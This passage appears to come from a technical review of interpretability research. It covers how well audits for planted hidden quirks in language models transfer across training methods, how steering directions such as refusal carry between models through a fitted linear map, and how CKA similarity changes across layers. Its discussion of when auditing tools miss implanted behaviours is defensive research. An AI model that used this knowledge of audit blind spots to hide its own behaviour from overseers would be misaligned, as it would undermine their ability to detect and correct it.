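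These figures show how badly a detection rate can transfer. An auditor who starts at even odds, uses an oracle that finds a quirk 41% of the time and finds nothing should still put the chance of a quirk at 37%. If the real detection rate is 6%, the chance is 48%, so finding nothing is almost no evidence against a quirk. In both cases the quirk is present and equally visible in behaviour, but the models store it differently.

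For the same reason, a ranking of tools from one test model may fail on another. Suppose tool X finds a quirk in 60% of tries on a model trained on conversations, and tool Y finds it in 40%. On a distilled model, X finds it in 10% and Y in 30% (invented numbers). Someone who tested only the first model would choose X. The study doesn't directly show such a reversal, because its tools have different scoring scales and the two lenses are tested without the step where a language model has to guess the quirk. But the order of the training methods changed from tool to tool, and that kind of interaction can reverse a ranking of tools.

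Random variation in training is probably not the cause. Shuffling the order of the training data changed the scores much less than changing the method did. However, the researchers checked this only on the cake quirk, which was hard to detect and so left little room for the scores to vary. The models are also small and their quirks harmless, so it is unknown how large these effects would be in a large model with a dangerous behaviour.

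Most of the strong results required access to the model from before the quirk was added. Comparing two models can also produce errors, such as the crosscoder features that wrongly appeared to be specific to the chat model. An auditor of a new frontier model may also have no suitable earlier version to compare it with.

### Carrying a direction through a linear map

All of these tools were refitted or recomputed for each model. Armstrong and colleagues instead carried finished ones across, using 11 models from five families with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They ran the same prompts through a source model and a target model and fitted a linear map from one set of activations to the other by ridge regression:

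$$W = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Y$$

Matching rows of $X$ and $Y$ hold the two models' centred activations for the same prompt, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty on large weights. A direction from the source model was then mapped through $W$ and applied to the target model. Recovery is the effect of the mapped direction as a percentage of the effect of the target's own direction.

| Text used to fit the map | Refusal steering | Science questions (ARC) | TruthfulQA |
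|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions from nine domains | 54% | 16% | 77% |
| The same, plus task prompts | 102% | 88% | 98% |
| The same, plus similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% |
| Mathematics questions only | 2% | −66% | 15% |

The refusal column measures how often the target refuses harmless prompts when steered towards refusal. The other columns use a direction to pick the correct answer from several options, and a negative value means the direction did worse than the target's ordinary choice. Random directions recovered at most 1% of the refusal effect. 32 unlabelled task prompts were enough to recover 102% of it.

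The mathematics behind ridge regression explains why the text matters so much. If the fitting prompts vary along some direction with a total squared variation of $e$, the map keeps a fraction $e/(e+\lambda)$ of anything along it. The fraction is close to one where the prompts vary a lot and zero where they don't vary at all. The coverage score $c$ is the length of the source direction $\delta$ after this shrinking, divided by its original length:

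$$c = \frac{\|\delta\,(X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^\top X\|}{\|\delta\|}$$

For example, if a direction has a component of 0.8 that the prompts cover fully and a perpendicular component of 0.6 that they never touch, $c$ is 0.8. Armstrong and colleagues prove that if the two models' activations correspond linearly, the angle $\theta$ between the expected carried direction and the target's own satisfies

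$$\sin\theta \le \kappa\sqrt{1-c^2}$$

where $\kappa$ is at least 1 and depends on the pair of models. For refusal, $c$ was 0.88 with ordinary questions and 0.995 with task prompts. In the best case, where $\kappa$ is 1, this limits the angle to 28 degrees and 6 degrees. Refusal runs with $c$ of at least 0.95 recovered 99% of the effect on average, and those below 0.8 recovered 4%.

Coverage depends on the form of the prompts as well as their topic. The ordinary questions included 600 from ARC, yet recovery on ARC was only 16%. The direction for correct answers applies to a question followed by a candidate answer, but the fitting prompts contained only questions.

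### Differences between targets that disappeared

Refusal steering worked poorly on some target models because of the text used to fit the map. When that text was ordinary questions, average recovery was 12% on Qwen2.5-7B and 81% on Gemma-2-2B. When it included task prompts, every target reached at least 97%. A team that had used only ordinary questions would have reported that Qwen represents refusal differently.

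Other apparent differences also have simpler explanations. Directions for correct answers on ARC carried over well from the larger models, with every source from 2.6 billion parameters upwards recovering at least 86%. The two smallest sources recovered from −25% to 89%, but the original direction had hardly worked on those models, so there was little effect to carry over. It changed accuracy from 37% to 34% on Llama-3.2-1B and from 45% to 49% on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Results also depended on the layer. Qwen2.5-72B's own refusal direction had no effect a quarter or half of the way through the network and full effect at three quarters, so a replication at the usual halfway layer would have found no effect.

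The experiment doesn't show that the refusal mechanism corresponds across models, though Armstrong and colleagues take the 102% as evidence that it does. When the fitting prompts include harmful and harmless requests, the regression can learn where the target model places each kind, as long as the source model separates them linearly. The carried direction would then match the target's own even if the source separated the requests by vocabulary. Fitting the same map from a source with random weights would test this possibility, but the controls didn't include this. The 54% from ordinary questions, which contain no such requests, may be better evidence of shared structure.

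The average also leaves out targets without a working direction of their own. Mistral-7B, for example, refused only 9% of harmful prompts to begin with, so it didn't count as a refusal target. The results therefore concern models that have the behaviour. They also cover only single directions, so SAE features and circuits might need a different kind of map.

### Similarity before and after the decision

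Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, suggest a limit on what can carry over. They compared 14 models on 800 reasoning problems using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which needs no fitted map:

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

Usama and Chang use a similarity score that is 1 when two models arrange a set of problems in the same way, apart from rotation and overall scale. They split each model at the first layer where a probe can predict better than chance whether the model will answer correctly. Average similarity was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. They conclude that findings about how models process input should transfer, but findings about late reasoning circuits probably won't.

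Models with random weights scored 0.864, so architecture and shared input could account for nearly all of the high figure. The low figure is hard to reconcile with their other results, which include a similarity of 0.917 in deep layers. A probe may also perform above chance long before the model's answer is fixed, so the layers after the split could include much of the middle of the network.

Armstrong and colleagues also measured CKA, using other prompts and scaling every activation to the same length. It was 0.84 halfway through the network and 0.76 at the final layer. The scaling could explain some of the disagreement, since massive activations can dominate both CKA and explained variance. Their other measurements do show a decline with depth. A map fitted on all nine domains explained 62% of the variance in the target's activations a quarter of the way through the network and 34% at the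 end.

Later layers probably correspond less well, but the drop to 0.274 may depend on how Usama and Chang divided the layers. The directions for correct answers came from three quarters of the way through the network, and with suitable fitting text they still recovered 88% to 98% of the target's own effect.
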